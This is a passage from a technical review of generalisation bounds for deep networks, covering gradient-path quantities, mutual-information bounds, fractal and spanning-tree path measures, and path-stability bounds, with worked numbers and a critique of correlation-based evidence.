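where L is the training loss and G is the squared length of the gradient on a single example, averaged over the training set and added up over training time. Γ is small if the network fits its examples quickly, because the gradients then soon shrink. Random labels keep the gradients large for longer. In the special case of kernel regression from zero, Γ reduces to the expression of Arora and colleagues, apart from a constant.

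Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 400 hidden units on 4,000 images of cats and dogs for 8,000 steps of size 0.01, which gives a training time of 80. If the loss fell by 0.6 and every gradient kept a length of 1, Γ would be 0.22. If instead the gradients shrank fast enough for G to be 5, Γ would be 0.055. In their experiment, Γ and the generalisation gap both rose at first and then levelled off, while a norm-based bound ended at 12,557. Γ also rose with the gap as they replaced more of the labels with random ones.

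The theorem adds two terms to Γ. One is an allowance for bad luck, about 0.12 in this experiment. The other is a remainder that, for non-convex losses and long training, is of order √(T/n), or 0.14 before including constants that depend on how steep and curved the loss is. The remainder is therefore about as large as Γ could be, and is negligible only when T is below about ln√n, or 4 here.

The full bound exceeds Γ by much more for SGD. Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on all of CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 for 50 epochs, and Γ again followed the generalisation gap. But the proof for SGD adds a term 3√(T ln n / (2n)), where T is the number of batches. With about 19,500 batches and 50,000 images, this term alone is 4.4, which makes the full bound vacuous for this run even though its main term is informative.

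### Information about the training set

A run visits many networks, and a user may stop at any of them. Some bounds therefore control the largest generalisation gap on the whole path. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, show that most of these bounds have the same form. Up to constants, with probability at least 1 − ζ,

largest gap on the path ≤ √( (C + I + ln(1/ζ)) / n )

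C measures the complexity of the path, and I measures how strongly the path depends on the training data.

The bound needs both C and I. Suppose someone fixes 5,000 networks before seeing the data, so that C is ln 5,000 and I is zero. The Occam bound, with equal weight on each network, then limits every gap to about 1.1 points for 50,000 examples at 95% confidence. But training uses the data to choose its networks, so all 5,000 networks on a training path could have memorised the training set.

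Mutual information is the usual way to measure this dependence. I(W; S) is the average amount by which knowing the final weights W reduces our uncertainty about the training set S. Xu and Raginsky proved in 2017 that, for losses between 0 and 1,

expected generalisation gap ≤ √( I(W; S) / 2n )

If an algorithm ignores its training data, its output has no mutual information with the data and the expected generalisation gap is zero. A network that memorises n random labels from ten classes has at least n ln 10 nats of information about them, so the bound is at least 1.07, as the Occam bound was for such labels.

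However, mutual information can be infinite even for algorithms with a small generalisation gap. The model that averages n labels has an expected gap of only 2σ²/n, but if the labels are Gaussian, the average is an exact real number computed from them, so its mutual information with the data is infinite. Mutual information is also infinite for ordinary gradient descent on continuous data.

Adding random noise to every training step makes the information finite and lets us bound it along the path. *An Effective Gram Matrix Characterizes Generalization in Deep Networks* (2025) traces bounds of this kind back to Xu and Raginsky and to Mou and colleagues. If a step of size η uses a gradient of length at most 1 and adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ to each weight, it can reveal at most η²/(2τ²) units of information. With η = τ = 0.01, this is half a unit per step. After 500,000 steps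 on 50,000 examples, the bound is 1.6. In a network with a million weights, the noise added at each step has a total length of about 10, a thousand times that of the longest possible gradient step. Less noise would make training possible but would also make the bound larger.

Better estimates of the information cannot fix this in general. Livni showed in 2023 that in some convex problems, any algorithm that gets close to the lowest true loss must have mutual information that grows with the number of weights. One pass of SGD solves these problems with a number of examples that doesn't depend on the number of weights, so the bound doesn't explain its success. In the same year, Haghifam and colleagues proved that several information-based frameworks, including versions that add Gaussian noise to the final weights, cannot give the best known rates for gradient descent on convex problems.

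Path bounds often use an even larger quantity, the total mutual information, which replaces the average with a maximum over all events. According to Leroux and colleagues, no usable bound on this quantity exists for SGD or Adam on deep networks.

### The shape of the path

Researchers have made more progress on measuring C, for example by the fractal dimension of the path. If the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the path grows like r^(−D) as r shrinks, the path has dimension D. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled square has dimension 2, while a jagged path can have a dimension between these or higher. Şimşekli and colleagues used this dimension in a 2020 bound for a set of weights fixed in advance. The number of weights does not matter if the dimension is low. With 50,000 examples and losses between 0 and 1 that change no faster than the weights, the bound is about 0.03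 for a set of dimension 2 and above 20 for a set of dimension one million.

A real run, however, visits finitely many points. Once the balls are small enough that each covers only one point, shrinking them further doesn't increase the count, so every run has a fractal dimension of zero. Andreeva and colleagues therefore proposed measures in 2024 that suit a finite set of points.

The first uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. The weighted length of the tree is the sum of the link lengths, each raised to a power α between 0 and 1. Suppose six points on a line lie at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The links have lengths 0.1, 0.1, 4.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so with α = ½ the weighted length is 3.5. Six evenly spaced points over the same range give 5.1. By this measure, a path whose points cluster in a few places is simpler than one whose points are spread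 out. The difference depends on α, since with α = 1 both lengths are 5.2.

The other measure is positive magnitude, which estimates how many distinct points a set contains at a given scale. For two points a distance r apart, at scale k, it equals 2/(1 + e^(−kr)). This rises from about 1 when the points nearly coincide to about 2 when they are far apart.

Both measures enter the bounds through a logarithm, so their effect is small. With the same assumptions on the loss, α = 1 and 50,000 examples, the path term is about 3.8 points for a tree of length 10 and 4.3 points for a tree of length 100. Whether the bound is useful depends on the information term, which nobody can compute for these runs.

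### Stability of the whole path

*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Tuci, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) replaces the information term with a stability assumption. Suppose we train on two datasets that differ in J examples, with the same random choices, and pick any network on the first path, possibly using the data to choose it. The path is stable with constant β if the second path always contains a network whose loss on any example differs from the chosen network's by at most βJ, averaged over the random choices.

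The proof divides the training set into blocks of J examples. Replacing one block with fresh examples changes the losses along the path by at most βJ. The new path doesn't depend on the old block, so ordinary uniform convergence applies to that block, as if someone had fixed the networks in advance. For a path of T networks and losses between 0 and 1, this gives

expected largest gap ≤ 2 √( 2 ln T / J ) + 2βJ

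Larger blocks shrink the first term but increase the second. With one example per block, the bound matches the one-example stability bound, apart from a factor of two. With the whole training set in one block and β = 0, it becomes a uniform convergence bound over a fixed set. Tuci and colleagues also proved versions in which the fractal dimension, the tree length or the positive magnitude replaces ln T. These bounds shrink like β^(1/3), so if β falls like 1/n, halving them takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for most other bounds.

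They tested the formula on a vision transformer (ViT) trained on CIFAR-100 and on GraphSAGE, a network for graphs, trained on MNIST digits converted to graphs. They trained each network to convergence with Adam, then trained it for 500 more steps on new data and measured the largest gap in error rate during those steps. To estimate β, they replaced 50 training examples and trained again. The last column below gives the formula's value for their measured β and blocks of 250 examples.

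| Network | Step size | Batch size | Measured β | Largest gap | Reported bound | Bound with blocks of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | larger | 64 | 0.000472 | 10.2% | 104% | 68% |
| ViT | larger | 128 | 0.000552 | 12.8% | 105% | 72% |
| ViT | smaller | 64 | 0.000216 | 7.2% | 68% | 55% |
| ViT | smaller | 128 | 0.000224 | 6.4% | 69% | 56% |
| GraphSAGE | larger | 64 | 0.000256 | 5.5% | 76% | 57% |
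| GraphSAGE | larger | 128 | 0.000264 | 5.2% | 76% | 58% |
| GraphSAGE | smaller | 64 | 0.000064 | 4.6% | 48% | 48% |
| GraphSAGE | smaller | 128 | 0.000080 | 4.8% | 49% | 49% |

The reported bounds are 8 to 15 times the measured gaps, and six of the eight are below 100%. The figures match blocks of 50 to 250 examples, and larger blocks would have brought all eight below 100%.

The weak point is the estimate of β. Tuci and colleagues call it optimistic because nobody can check every possible example, but the problem may be larger. β is defined by the example on which the two networks differ most. Their estimate may instead be an average over examples, since all eight values are whole multiples of 1/125,000, which is what averaging over their 500 held-out examples, 5 random seeds and 50 replacements would produce. If a single image had more than about a 7% chance of switching between right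 and wrong, β would be above 0.0015, and no block size would bring the bound below 100%.

The β derived from theory is not small enough either. For convex losses with bounded curvature, the proof adds up the one-example stability of every network on the path. With gradients of length at most 1, steps of size 0.01, 500 steps and 50,000 examples, this gives β = 0.05 and a bound of about 320%. In practice, computing the bound therefore requires a finished run and at least one more run on altered data, and the result is only an estimate of the guarantee. These values also use only the number of steps and β, so they do not test whether the shape of the path matters.

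### Correlation with the gap is not an explanation

The main evidence for the path measures is that they correlate with the generalisation gap. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (Dupuis, Shariatian and colleagues, 2025) extends the same reasoning beyond classifiers, applying bounds based on gradient lengths and on path topology to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

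A correlation between Γ and the gap within one run is weak evidence. Under gradient flow, Γ can never fall, because the total drop in the training loss and the accumulated gradients can only grow. If the network gradually overfits during a run, Γ will therefore rise along with the gap, just as the number of steps does. The experiment with random labels is more informative because it changes the data and keeps the network and training procedure the same.

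Comparisons between runs have a different problem, because changing the step size can alter both the path and the gap. Tuci and colleagues report that smaller values of β consistently come with smaller gaps. In the table, this holds when the step size changes. When only the batch size changes, β and the gap move in the same direction in two of the four pairs and in opposite directions in the other two, as expected by chance. Most of these differences are small, so the experiment cannot show whether β helps predict the gap once the step size is known.

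Tuci and colleagues also found that the slope relating tree length to the gap grew with the number of examples, and they take this as strong support for their theorem. But the theorem only gives an upper bound on the gap for a given tree, so it is compatible with many different slopes. The correlation itself was weaker on larger training sets, especially for GraphSAGE.

Practical uses need only the correlation. Chen and colleagues (2023) sampled 100 architectures at random, trained each for two epochs, and chose the one with the lowest sum of training loss and a quantity similar to Γ. The chosen networks averaged 93.8% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 94.4% of the best architecture available. Because the sum includes the training loss, the result does not show how much the path quantity contributed.

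An explanation of generalisation would have to hold under changes to the weights that leave the network's function the same. One such change is to multiply one layer of a ReLU network by a positive constant and divide another by it. This rescaling undermines plain sharpness as an explanation, and it also changes the length of the spanning tree without changing the generalisation gap. The theorem can compensate through a constant that measures how fast the loss changes with the weights, but the correlation experiments compare the gap with the tree length alone.
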